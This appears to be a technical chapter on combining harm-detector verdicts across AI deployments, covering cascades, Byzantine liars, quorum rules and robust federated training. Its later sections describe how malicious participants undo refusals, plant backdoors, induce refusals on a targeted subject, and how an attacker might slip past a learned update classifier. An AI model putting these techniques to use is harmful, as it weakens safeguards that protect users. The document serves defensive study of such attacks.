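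A test with real models on payment approvals supports the same conclusion. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that, at equal safety, a rule counting independent evidence sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule counting votes blocked 7.4%.

The hospital therefore needs to know where its 19 "safe" reports came from. If 12 deployments ran one vendor's scanner on the same file and 7 ran another's, the hospital should count the reports as two observations, or fewer if both vendors rely on the same list of known attacks. However, a list of sources can never be complete. Two scanners with nothing visible in common may have learned from the same training data, so the operator should check the list against measured errors.

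### Verdicts that deployments copy from one another

Independent detectors can still produce dependent reports if operators look at the pool before reporting. Suppose the 20 deployments report in turn, and each operator sees the earlier reports. Each operator starts from even odds and reports whichever answer is more probable given the earlier reports and their own detector's result. This is a sensible way for each operator to decide.

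Suppose the package is malicious. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the first two detectors both miss it and their operators report "safe". The third detector raises an alert, but two "safe" reports outweigh one alert, so the third operator also reports "safe". The fourth operator can work out that the third would have reported "safe" whatever its detector found. It therefore has only the first two reports and its own detector to go on, and it reports "safe" as well. Every later operator does the same for the same reason. This is called a **cascade**, and here it gives the package 20 "safe" reports even though about 14 of the detectors would be expected to have flagged it.

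If the 20 reports were independent, they would divide the odds of harm by about 34 trillion. But they contain only two observations, which divide the odds by 23. If all 20 operators had reported their own detectors' results, the combined evidence would have pointed toward safety for about 1 malicious package in 66,000, compared with at least 1 in 25 when they report in turn.

Cascades towards "harmful" start even more easily in this network, because one alert outweighs one "safe" report. The first detector raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless packages. When it does, the second operator and everyone after it will report "harmful" whatever their own detectors find.

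A majority vote can fail even when only some deployments copy. Suppose that a share c of a large network repeats the first report and the rest report their own detectors' results. If the first report calls a malicious package "safe", the share of correct reports is (1 − c) × 0.8. The majority is right only if this share is more than one half, so it fails once more than 37.5% of the deployments copy, however large the network is.

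The remedy is for every deployment to report its local verdict, the one it formed before seeing the pool. The pool can enforce this by withholding its totals from a deployment until that deployment has reported. Operators can still act on the combined evidence, as long as they do not report the resulting decision as new evidence. In the example above, the third operator would report "harmful" but might still reasonably install the package.

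Copying is harder to notice when a detector has installed a detection rule from the pool. If the detector raises an alert only because that rule matched, the alert repeats whatever report produced the rule. Deployments should send the name and origin of the rule that fired, so that the pool can count all reports derived from one original finding as a single report. A deployment that has run the package itself and seen it contact an outside server has something new to report, even if the pool's warning prompted the test.

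### When some contributors lie

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) analyses a network of sensors in which an attacker has taken over a fraction α. Each sensor sends one bit, "signal" or "no signal", to a central point that combines the bits. The mathematics fits a pool of deployments if "signal" stands for "harmful".

Suppose every Byzantine contributor flips its verdict, reporting "safe" when its detector raises an alert and "harmful" when it does not. If the package is malicious, a "harmful" report can come from an honest contributor whose detector caught it or from a liar whose detector missed it. If the package is harmless, the report can come from an honest contributor's false alarm or from a liar whose detector correctly found nothing. The probabilities of a "harmful" report are therefore

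if the package is malicious: (1 − α) × 0.8 + α × 0.2 = 0.8 − 0.6α

if the package is harmless: (1 − α) × 0.05 + α × 0.95 = 0.05 + 0.9α

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a "harmful" report from the pool. The hospital can do the same calculation for "safe" reports to find how many it needs to outweigh its own alert. That alert keeps its full ratio of 16 because the hospital knows its own detector's report isn't falsified.

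| Share of liars (α) | Likelihood ratio of a "harmful" report | Factor by which a "safe" report divides the odds | Break-even number of "safe" reports | Whole reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4.75 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | none | no number |

The first few liars reduce the value of "harmful" reports the most. One liar in ten lowers it from 16 to 5.3, because honest detectors rarely raise false alarms and even a few invented ones outnumber them. "Safe" reports lose value more slowly at first. At α = 0.45, the hospital would need all 19 other deployments to contradict it.

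At one half the pool is useless, and the proof is short. Write s for the detectors' sensitivity and r for their false-positive rate. The difference between the two probabilities of a "harmful" report is

[(1 − α)s + α(1 − s)] − [(1 − α)r + α(1 − r)] = (1 − 2α)(s − r)

When α = 1/2, this is zero for all values of s and r, so a "harmful" report is equally probable for a malicious and a harmless package, and so is a "safe" report. Because the reports are independent once the truth is fixed, any full set of them is also equally probable in both cases, and by Bayes' rule the reports do not change the odds that the package is malicious. Better detectors do not help, because they also make the liars' reports more reliably false.

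Liars can also make the reports uninformative when they are more than half of the contributors. If 80% of contributors always lied, the pool could reverse every report, but the liars can prevent this by flipping only 62.5% of their verdicts, so that half of all reports are flipped. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) shows that when α is below one half, liars in a very large network do the most harm by flipping every verdict. The paper also considers a pool that knows only an upper limit on α. Such a pool should plan for the limit, and if there are fewer liars, the guaranteed rate at which errors shrink as the network grows still holds.

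These results assume that the reports are independent given the truth, all detectors have the same error rates, messages reach the pool unaltered, and nobody has compromised the pool itself. They also assume that each liar acts alone and knows only what its own detector found, and that the hospital's detector is trustworthy. If there were a 10% chance that someone had reversed the hospital's own verdicts, its alert would have a ratio of 5.3. With liars making up 10% of the pool, two "safe" reports would then outweigh the alert, instead of three.

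The assumption about what liars know is doubtful for malicious software, because a package's author knows that it is malicious. Liars who know the truth can report the opposite every time, even when their detectors are wrong. The probability of a "harmful" report becomes 0.8(1 − α) for a malicious package and 0.05 + 0.95α for a safe one, and the two are equal when α is 3/7, or about 43%. The number of "safe" reports the hospital needs is still 3 at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 0.2, but at α = 0.4 it is 31 instead of 10, which is more than the network has.

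### Shared errors and lies together

A network can have both shared errors and liars, and the effective number of votes gives a rough way to account for both. If the errors of the other 19 deployments are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, their reports are worth about 2.4 independent ones. With no liars, the break-even number is 1.8, so 19 "safe" reports outweigh the hospital's alert, and four would be enough. With 10% liars, the break-even number is 2.3, which takes 16 reports to reach. With 20% liars, it is 3.2, but reports this correlated are never worth more than 2.6 independent ones, so no number of "safe" reports would be enough.

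An operator can also calculate how independent the contributors must be for their reports to carry a given number of votes. For 19 reports to be worth 3.2 votes, φ must be below about 0.28. If the operator expects 20% of contributors to lie and can't get φ that low, a "safe" count alone should not override an alert, and the operator has to look at the evidence behind the reports.

This calculation is only a guide. The formula for n_eff was designed for averages, whereas the calculation multiplies likelihood ratios. Liars who work together also introduce a correlation that tests on honest detectors will miss. The calculation also treats the hospital's alert as independent of the other sites' errors, which is unlikely if all 20 run the same product. The same version of a deterministic detector should return the same result for the same file, so when it flags the package at one site and clears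 it at 19, the first thing to check is whether the files, settings or machines differ. If the 19 clearances have a common cause, they count as a single "safe" report, which does not outweigh an alert.

### Rules that limit the number of liars

Probabilities are awkward to use when liars coordinate, because the package's author may control several deployments and make them all report "safe". Computer scientists usually assume instead that at most f of n contributors are Byzantine and ask what holds in the worst case.

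If at most f contributors lie, any f + 1 matching reports must include an honest one. Suppose that up to 4 of the 20 deployments in the network may be lying. In the table above, 4 "safe" reports are needed when a fifth of contributors lie, but that assumes each liar acts alone. Four liars controlled by one person could supply all 4 reports. Five "safe" reports guarantee only one from an honest contributor, which isn't enough to outweigh an alert, so the hospital should wait for at least six.

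For factual checks that every honest contributor gets right, such as whether a file has a given digital fingerprint, n only needs to be greater than 2f. At least f + 1 contributors are then honest, so the true answer always collects at least f + 1 reports, and a false one collects at most f. With n = 2f, equal numbers of liars and honest contributors can back opposite answers, and the count can't show which group is honest. A network of 20 can therefore tolerate 9 liars on such checks.

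The requirement rises to n greater than 3f if a contributor can tell different receivers different things, as when deployments message each other directly and a liar reports "safe" to the hospital and "harmful" to the school. Liars may also stay silent, so no receiver can safely wait for more than n − f reports. Any two groups of n − f contributors share at least n − 2f members. If n − 2f is greater than f, at least one shared member is honest and told both groups the same thing, which prevents the groups from certifying opposite answers. The network of 20 can tolerate 6 liars under these conditions. If everyone reports to one pool that publishes the same record to all members, the looser 2f rule is enough for factual checks, but members then need a way to confirm that they all see the same record.

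These rules all protect against liars, but none protects against honest mistakes, which are the subject of He and Yu's paper on honest quorums. In their opening example, several AI reviewers examine a request to give an account write access to a live system. Every reviewer is who it claims to be, follows the voting procedure and sends one consistent answer. Enough of them approve the request, but the change breaks a security boundary. He and Yu call this the **honest quorum problem**. A quorum is the number of approvals that a decision requires, and "honest" means only that the reviewers followed the procedure.

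He and Yu prove that if there is no limit on how often honest reviewers err together, no rule based only on who voted and how can guarantee against wrong approvals. The same set of signed approvals could accompany a safe change or an unsafe one, and such a rule must treat both alike. A guarantee needs something more, such as a mechanical test of the claim, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a measured limit on joint errors. They also show that if a group of identical reviewers can approve a change by itself, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance that the whole group errs together, and adding more copies does not lower it.

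When a measured limit exists, they turn it into a voting threshold. Let e be the largest number of honest contributors likely to support the same false claim, and u the largest number likely to withhold support from a true one. To accept a claim, a network of n contributors should require q reports, where

q > f + e  and  q ≤ n − f − u

The first condition prevents liars and honestly mistaken contributors from reaching the quorum together. The second ensures that a true claim can still reach it when every liar stays silent and u honest contributors are mistaken or unavailable. If senders can tell different receivers different things, 2q − n must also be greater than f. With no honest errors, the conditions reduce to n greater than 2f, or n greater than 3f if senders can tell different receivers different things.

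False clearances and false alarms need separate limits because honest detectors make the two errors at different rates. Suppose that 3 of the 20 deployments may be lying and that the 17 honest ones err independently. There is a 99% chance that at most 8 honest detectors miss a given malicious package, and a 99% chance that at most 3 raise an alert on a given harmless one. To clear a package, the network should require more than 3 + 8 = 11 "safe" reports and at most 20 − 3 − 3 = 14. To condemn one, it should require more than 3 + 3 = 6 alerts and at most 20 − 3 − 8 = 9. It could, for instance, clear packages at 12 "safe" reports, condemn them at 7 alerts, and leave the rest undecided. A single majority threshold for both decisions would require more alerts than necessary to condemn a package.

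Shared errors can leave no workable threshold. If 10 of the 17 honest deployments run the same detector on the same file, all 10 miss a malicious package together 20% of the time and flag a harmless one together 5% of the time. Under the same 99% standard, clearing a package would require at least 17 "safe" reports, but the network could reliably expect only 6 for a harmless package. He and Yu give a hypothetical example with seven reviewers, one of them Byzantine. They find no usable threshold for seven copies of one model, while for a mixed group the only usable threshold is five approvals.

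The value of f is itself a guess, and it can rise while a network is running. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a single compromised agent can spread malicious intent to other agents that trust it, until the attacker has compromised the whole network. A single operator may also control many contributors. If one vendor runs 7 of the 20 deployments, a break-in at that vendor creates 7 Byzantine contributors at once, more than the 3f rule allows. And if registering a deployment is cheap, the author of a malicious package can register as many as the quorum requires. The network should therefore count operators instead of deployments, limit how many reports any one company can contribute to a decision, and make it costly to join under a new name. (False reports raise a similar problem when deployments train a detector together,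 though there they are numerical updates to a model.)

### Letting AI agents settle the verdict among themselves

The counting rules are fixed procedures that ordinary software can carry out. A designer might prefer to let the deployments' AI agents exchange arguments until they agree, hoping the agents will notice when a lone dissenter has the better evidence. Some evidence exists on whether agents can reach agreement at all.

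In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of language-model agents about the easiest agreement problem. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposed number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded only if all honest agents ended with the same number and that number had been one of their starting numbers.

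In 600 runs with no liars, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. Groups using the larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and those using the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present, when none were, reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The authors then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of Byzantine agents. Even one made success much rarer. When groups failed, they nearly always ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number. The Byzantine agents could not tell different agents different things and followed only one strategy, so a more capable attacker might do more damage. Both models are also small by current standards and come from one family, so the success rates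 are a poor guide to how leading models would perform.

For a network that decides about packages, how it fails matters as much as how often. If a discussion stalls, an agent waiting to install a package falls back on its default, so whoever set that default has in effect made the decision. If the default is to install after a delay, an attacker only has to prolong the discussion. With a fixed counting rule, the pool can at least report immediately that neither threshold has been reached.

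*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a more structured form of discussion. Each agent writes its own answer and scores the answers it receives from its neighbours. It then discards the F lowest-scoring ones, where F is the number of Byzantine neighbours it expects, and uses the rest to revise its own answer. The scheme treats honest but unreliable agents as temporarily Byzantine, because they may recover in later rounds. According to *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), the scheme restored accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions when Byzantine agents were present. A capable agent can often recognise a good answer to such questions. A detector that has missed an attack is less able to judge the answers it receives, and may give its lowest score to the one neighbour that caught the attack.

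The same paper notes that classical agreement protocols work on values that are identical byte for byte, which free text from language models does not provide. Two agents may write "exfiltrates credentials" and "sends passwords to an outside host" about the same behaviour, and a protocol that compares text would record a disagreement. Reports that the pool will count should therefore have a fixed format, with the file's fingerprint, the definition of harm, the detector and its version, the source of the evidence, and the local verdict. Agents can attach explanations for a person or another model to read when the count is inconclusive.

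## Training a shared harm detector with participants who cannot all be trusted

Exchanging reports about a package does not change the deployments' detectors. If the hospital has seen an attack that the school has not, the school's detector may still miss the next variant. The deployments could instead train one detector on all their examples, but these include patients' questions, pupils' conversations and a firm's source code, which most operators would be unwilling or forbidden to hand over.

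In **federated learning**, participants train a shared model by keeping their own data and sending only numerical changes to the model. This protects confidentiality, but a false change is harder to recognise than a false verdict because nobody can read a few million numbers and tell how they will affect the detector.

### A round of training

A detector's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, describe the usual procedure, which repeats the same round many times:

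1. The server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each participant subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the differences, its *update*, to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and sends out the result.

With n participants whose updates are g₁ to gₙ, the new model is

new parameters = old parameters + (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

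A common version, Federated Averaging, gives more weight to participants with more training examples.

Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, used federated learning to train a small detector for prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. Jayathilaka divided 407 prompts among three simulated participants with very different shares of malicious prompts, about 10% at one and about 90% at another. After ten rounds, the shared detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, as did a detector trained on the same data in one place. The test was small and evidently easy. It included only 51 malicious prompts, so the true miss rate could be nearly 6% even though the detector missed none. Still, plain averaging worked despite the different base rates, at least when every participant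 was honest.

### How one false update moves the average

Suppose all 20 deployments are training a detector together, and in one round the 19 honest ones each send an update that would raise a certain parameter by 0.1. The dishonest one can make the average update −0.1 by sending −3.9, since (19 × 0.1 − 3.9)/20 = −0.1, or make it −10 by sending −201.9. If it knows the sum S of the other updates, it can produce any average a by sending 20a − S, so there is no limit to how far it can move the model.

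The liar does not need to know S exactly, since it can get a good estimate of what the others are sending from the models the server sent out in earlier rounds. Zhu and colleagues note that a single malicious participant can keep the training from converging or steer it to a worse model. Weighting by the number of examples makes this easier, because a liar can claim to have a great many and the server, which never sees them, cannot check.

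### Rules for combining updates

**Robust aggregation** means combining reports so that a minority of false ones can have only a limited effect on the result. Most of the standard rules date from 2017 and 2018, and they assume that at most f of the n participants are Byzantine.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle of the n proposed changes to each parameter. The *trimmed mean* drops the f largest and f smallest changes to each parameter and averages the rest. With either rule, the liar who sends −201.9 has no more influence than one who sends a number slightly below everyone else's.

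*Krum* compares whole updates, so it can catch one whose parameters each look normal but form an unusual combination. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and f is the number that may be malicious. It then adopts the update with the smallest total. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.

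*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) added a preliminary step, *nearest-neighbour mixing*. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then applies one of the older rules to these averages. Mixing brings honest updates closer together, which makes it harder to pass off a false update as an honest one.

These rules are still in use, though mostly in research. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on the same family of rules and uses mixing to get the best guarantee. Some newer proposals let the server learn how much weight each participant deserves, as in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025). Others train a classifier to recognise malicious updates.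 Plain averaging also remains common, including in some 2026 work on safety training.

### How a robust rule silences an honest specialist

Suppose ten deployments are jointly estimating what percentage of packages that request access to stored records turn out to be malicious. Eight of them report 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3%. The hospital, where attackers plant packages aimed at patient records, truthfully reports 30%. The tenth participant lies and reports 0%. The nine honest reports average 5.1%, which is what the server would compute if it knew which report to exclude.

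| Rule (with f = 1) | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.6% | 0.5 points |
| Median | 2% | 3.1 points |
| Trimmed mean | 2% | 3.1 points |
| Krum | 2% | 3.1 points |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 1.8% | 3.3 points |

The trimmed mean discards the hospital's warning along with the liar's report of 0%. Mixing the reports before trimming does slightly worse, because it replaces each of the nine low reports with their average, which includes the liar's 0%. Trimming then removes what is left of the hospital's report. A second hospital that relied on the 2% figure would underestimate its own danger by a factor of fifteen.

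None of these rules has malfunctioned. Researchers now usually describe their quality with a property called **(f, κ)-robustness**, where κ (kappa) is a number that should be as small as possible. A rule F has this property if, for any n updates x₁ to xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the group S)

Here x̄ is the average of the group S, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. The squared error of the result is at most κ times the variance among the honest participants, whichever n − f participants those are and whatever the dishonest ones send.

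According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), the smallest κ that any rule can achieve is f/(n − 2f). With ten participants and one liar, it is 1/8. The variance of the nine honest reports is 77.9, so even a rule that achieves this κ may be off by up to √(77.9/8) = 3.12 points. The trimmed mean was off by 3.11. The guarantee allows such a large error because the honest reports vary so much, and almost all of that variance comes from the hospital. Without its report, the variance would be 0.5.

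### Why the server cannot tell who is honest

A cleverer rule would not solve the hospital's problem. Suppose instead that the participant reporting 30% is lying, perhaps a vendor that wants its competitors' packages blocked, and the one reporting 0% is honest. The honest average is then 1.8%, which is exactly what mixing followed by trimming returns. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The two honest averages are 3.33 points apart, so any answer is wrong by at least 1.67 points in one of the cases.

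Allouah and colleagues extend this argument to the training of a whole model. A participant's *loss* measures how badly the model fits that participant's data, and its *gradient* gives the direction and steepness in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. **Heterogeneity** is the extent to which honest deployments differ in their data, base rates or correct answers, and in training it appears as gradients that point in different directions. The paper limits it with two numbers, G and B. For every possible setting of the parameters,

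average of ‖gradient of i − mean gradient‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖mean gradient‖²

where both the averages and the mean are over honest participants. When the model is as good as it can be for the honest group as a whole, the mean gradient is zero and the remaining disagreement is at most G². B limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point. Earlier theory assumed that B was zero, which fails even for fitting a line by least squares.

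The **breakdown point** is the fraction of Byzantine contributors at which no method of combining can guarantee a bounded error. It is 1/2 when B is zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that in general it is

1/(2 + B²)

The share of liars must be strictly below the breakdown point. With 20 participants, B² = 1 gives a breakdown point of one third, so the network can tolerate at most 6 liars. B² = 3 gives one fifth, which lowers the maximum to 3.

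Even below the breakdown point, the liars can do harm. No method can guarantee an excess loss smaller than

(G²/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ is the least curvature of the honest group's loss. The table gives the second factor for 20 participants.

| Liars among 20 | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3.0 | no guarantee |
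| 9 | 4.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With B² = 1, six liars are within the limit, but the unavoidable error is 51 times as large as with one liar. A designer should therefore stay well below the breakdown point rather than treat it as a safe limit.

The proof resembles the example of the ten reports. Suppose there are 20 participants, up to 4 of whom are liars. Four participants' data favour one setting of the parameters, and another four favour a different setting. The remaining twelve slightly favour the second, but their losses are almost flat, meaning that both settings fit their data about equally well. Either group of four could be the liars, and the server receives identical messages in both cases. The best model for the honest participants is close to the first setting if the second group is lying, and at the second setting if the first group is. At or above the breakdown point,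 Allouah and colleagues can make the middle losses flatter and flatter while moving the two settings apart, without violating the limit on heterogeneity, so the error has no bound.

A shared harm detector could closely resemble this construction. Most deployments have few examples of attacks on patient records, so their losses hardly depend on how the detector treats such attacks. A few specialists and a few liars could then determine how it treats them, even though a large majority of participants are honest.

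Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each of which had images of only one digit. They combined mixing with four robust rules, and all four failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine.

### More data, and larger models

The limit of 1/(2 + B²) covers the worst case among all problems with a given G and B. Toso and colleagues show that the limit can be looser for regression, where a model predicts a number from other numbers, if every honest participant draws fresh data in each round. The quantity corresponding to B² is then inversely proportional to the number of fresh examples. With enough examples, the stricter limit no longer applies, and training converges whenever fewer than half of the participants are dishonest.

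This is encouraging for deployments with plenty of traffic, but even these lack fresh examples of rare attacks. The proof also assumes that the inputs have the same statistical shape at every site, which would hardly be true of a hospital and a school. Toso and colleagues leave fixed local datasets, participants who join only some rounds, and changing sets of attackers to future work. More data also does not remove the error caused by real differences between honest participants, such as the hospital and the software firm defining harm differently.

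Allouah and colleagues' lower bound on excess loss does not directly cover large neural networks. It assumes *strong convexity*, which roughly means that the honest group's loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, whereas a neural network's loss has many dips and flat regions. The bound still limits any method meant to work for every smooth loss, because such a method would also have to work for bowl-shaped ones. For losses that are not strongly convex, the paper's positive guarantee is only that training approaches a region where the mean gradient is small, up to an error that depends on G, B and κ. A model in that region may still perform poorly.

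Zhu and colleagues find that the median and trimmed mean both have a breakdown point of 1/2 when every participant's data come from the same source, but that the part of the error caused by dishonest participants can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 3.4 million trainable parameters, that factor is about 1,800. Their own methods avoid this growth but need more computation.

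A detector can also have a low average loss and still be unsafe. If one topic makes up a thousandth of the honest participants' data, the detector can fail on that topic completely while its average loss barely changes.

### Participants who weaken refusals

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) was the first work to show that malicious participants can undo a language model's safety training while helping to fine-tune it. They only need to train on unsafe data, and the server has difficulty telling their updates from those of honest participants.

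*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how many malicious participants this takes. In each run, ten participants fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by training an adapter, which adds 3.4 million parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. An automated judge then rated the model's responses to a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the share rated safe with plain averaging and with the strongest version of the paper's proposed defence.

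| Malicious participants | Safe responses, plain averaging | Safe responses, proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 75.8% | not reported here |
| 2 of 10 | 20.8% | 77.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 14.8% | 77.1% |
| 4 of 10 | 7.3% | 75.0% |
| 5 of 10 | 7.7% | 75.4% |

The model's score on a general helpfulness test did not fall, so an operator who checked only answer quality would not have noticed a problem.

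The older robust rules hardly helped. With three malicious participants, 20.6% of responses were safe under Multi-Krum and 11.4% under the trimmed mean, which did worse than plain averaging. Five other published defences did no better than Multi-Krum. When the honest participants trained on a different collection of conversations, Multi-Krum also did worse than plain averaging.

One likely reason is that the server drew only three of the ten participants at random for each round. If three of the ten are malicious, 22 of the 120 possible draws contain at least two of them. Malicious participants would then be the majority in about 18% of rounds, and no robust rule can be expected to work in those rounds. In the network of 20, with 4 malicious participants and 5 participants drawn per round, they would be the majority in only 3% of rounds, but there is a 96% chance of this happening at least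 once in 100 rounds. The limit on f has to hold in every round, so the server should include everyone or draw large groups.

In Tao and colleagues' defence, the server trains a simple classifier on labeled examples of honest and malicious updates before shared training begins. During shared training, the server gives less weight to participants whose updates look malicious, and it skips a round if nearly all the updates do. Because the defence relies on this classifier rather than on an honest majority, the results hold up even when half of the participants are malicious.

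### Unsafe data from honest participants

Federated training can weaken a model's refusals even when no participant is malicious. Deployments that collect examples of attacks will have unsafe text in their records, and they may train on it by mistake. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten participants who unknowingly fine-tuned a small model on data that was 40% harmful. The model complied with 10.8% of a set of harmful requests before training and 30.8% afterwards.

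The remedy has each participant run a small classifier over its own data and replace the response to any harmful request with a refusal. Compliance with harmful requests then fell to 14.0%, compared with 25.6% when participants deleted the harmful examples instead. The model still answered 94.4% of harmless requests that sound alarming, so the extra refusals had not made it noticeably overcautious. However, because the classifier runs on the participants' own machines, it protects against careless participants but not against one who switches it off.

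*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers outsiders who plant poisoned examples in the data that honest participants collect. These examples teach the model a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Rejecting whole participants is little use, because every participant may have some poisoned examples among many good ones. The backdoor began to appear when only about 2% of each participant's data was poisoned.

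An existing method for finding poisoned examples worked poorly when each participant ran it alone. In one test it found 49% of them, because no participant had enough data to see the pattern. Zhao and colleagues let participants share summaries of the patterns in their data, but not the data itself, and report finding between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples. Their method assumes that the server and all participants are honest, but a dishonest participant could send a false summary. They suggest combining the method with a separate defence against malicious participants.

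### Participants who cause refusals on a harmless topic

An attacker may also want a model to refuse too much. Similarly, they might want a shared harm detector to falsely flag every package from a competitor or every request from one group of users.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model than those now in general use. Ten participants trained it together, each sending an update in every round. One malicious participant made the model refuse 59% to 66% of harmless prompts about a chosen subject, averaged over four subjects. Refusals on other subjects stayed below 10%.

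With two malicious participants, the model refused 95% to 98% of harmless prompts about a political party. With each of four defences, including Multi-Krum, it still refused 91% to 97%. The model stayed as helpful as before on other topics, and its safety score fell only from 95 to between 85 and 91. The same defences did stop more familiar kinds of poisoning in this setting.

Two malicious participants in ten is well below one half, and also below the one quarter at which the digit classifier failed. The attack still succeeds because it needs only a small change to the model. A model with safety training already refuses some requests, so extending its refusals to one more subject takes less adjustment than teaching it new answers. Al Mamun and colleagues measured the updates and found that the malicious ones were closer to the previous round's model than the honest ones were, so a rule that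 rejects outliers would be more likely to reject an honest specialist's update than a malicious one.

A test on general traffic would also miss the problem. If only a handful of a few thousand ordinary requests concern the targeted subject, the overall false-positive rate will look normal. Each deployment would have to test the new detector on its own traffic, and even then it would find only attacks on subjects its users raise.

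### Attackers who know the defence

The mathematical guarantees hold up best against a well-informed attacker. The definition of (f, κ)-robustness allows dishonest participants to send anything, so knowing the aggregation rule does not help them exceed the bound. Zhu and colleagues likewise assume that attackers know the whole system and cooperate with each other. But these guarantees limit only the distance from an average or the overall loss, and an attacker can stay within those limits while ruining the detector's behaviour on one subject.

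Defences that learn to recognise malicious participants have the opposite weakness. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on updates made with the same two harmful datasets they used for the attacks, although they removed overlapping examples. In their main experiments, no attacker adjusts its updates to evade the classifier. The classifier works only if participants start their adapters from the same random numbers as the server did, and it needs retraining for a different base model. In the version with the best results, each participant trains a second adapter purely for inspection. A dishonest participant could presumably pass by training that adapter on harmless data.

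Some direct evidence suggests that such classifiers do not generalise to new targets. In a test outside federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues added examples of induced refusals to the training data of a classifier that inspects adapters for poisoning. They then gave it ten adapters that caused refusals on other subjects. The classifier labelled all ten clean, though it caught adapters with other kinds of poisoning.

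Learned weights have a similar problem. Parsa and colleagues' method favours participants whose updates agree with the direction that lowers the overall loss, on the premise that honest updates cluster together and malicious ones stand apart. That premise does not hold for the hospital's honest report, which stands apart, or for the updates that induced refusals, which did not. Their theory covers attackers with full knowledge of the system, and they tested the method against five kinds of attack on two datasets. They do identify a real fault in simpler defences, which remove suspects and then weight everyone else equally. This may leave some kinds of example badly underrepresented.

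*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* proposes a defence that does not require identifying malicious participants. After the participants have finished, the server fine-tunes the model on safety examples that it has generated itself. A malicious participant gains nothing by making its updates look honest, because the server repairs the model regardless of who damaged it. The defence is therefore a sensible last step for any network with a trustworthy server operator. However, it applies the server's definition of harm to every site, and it is unlikely to remove a refusal that the server does not know about. In Al Mamun and colleagues' tests outside federated learning, models still refused 19% to 27% of prompts on the targeted subjects after long further training on unrelated examples.

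The hospital's most promising way around these problems is to supply something besides an update, namely one of the malicious packages with no patient data attached. The server can then add the package to the tests that every new version of the detector must pass, so the hospital's warning no longer depends on how many others have seen the same attack. If the hospital cannot share an example, it can keep control of part of the detector and train that part on local data.

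## How much weight to give local data against the pool

Some questions depend on the site, such as whether a request for a password-guessing script is malicious, and no number of reports can settle them. The pool is still useful because the rate at which such requests turn out to be malicious elsewhere is some guide to the local rate. The pool's many cases come from sites with other users, so a deployment's own cases are more relevant, but there are usually few of them.

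Suppose the software firm's staff have reviewed 40 requests for password-guessing scripts and found that 2 (5%) were malicious. Across the rest of the network, 30% of such requests are malicious. The firm needs a base rate for its detector, and neither figure is adequate alone.

### Partial pooling among honest deployments

**Partial pooling** treats the pool's rate as if it were a certain number of extra local cases. If a deployment has found k harmful cases among m, and the pool's rate p counts as M cases, then

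estimated rate = (k + M × p) / (m + M)

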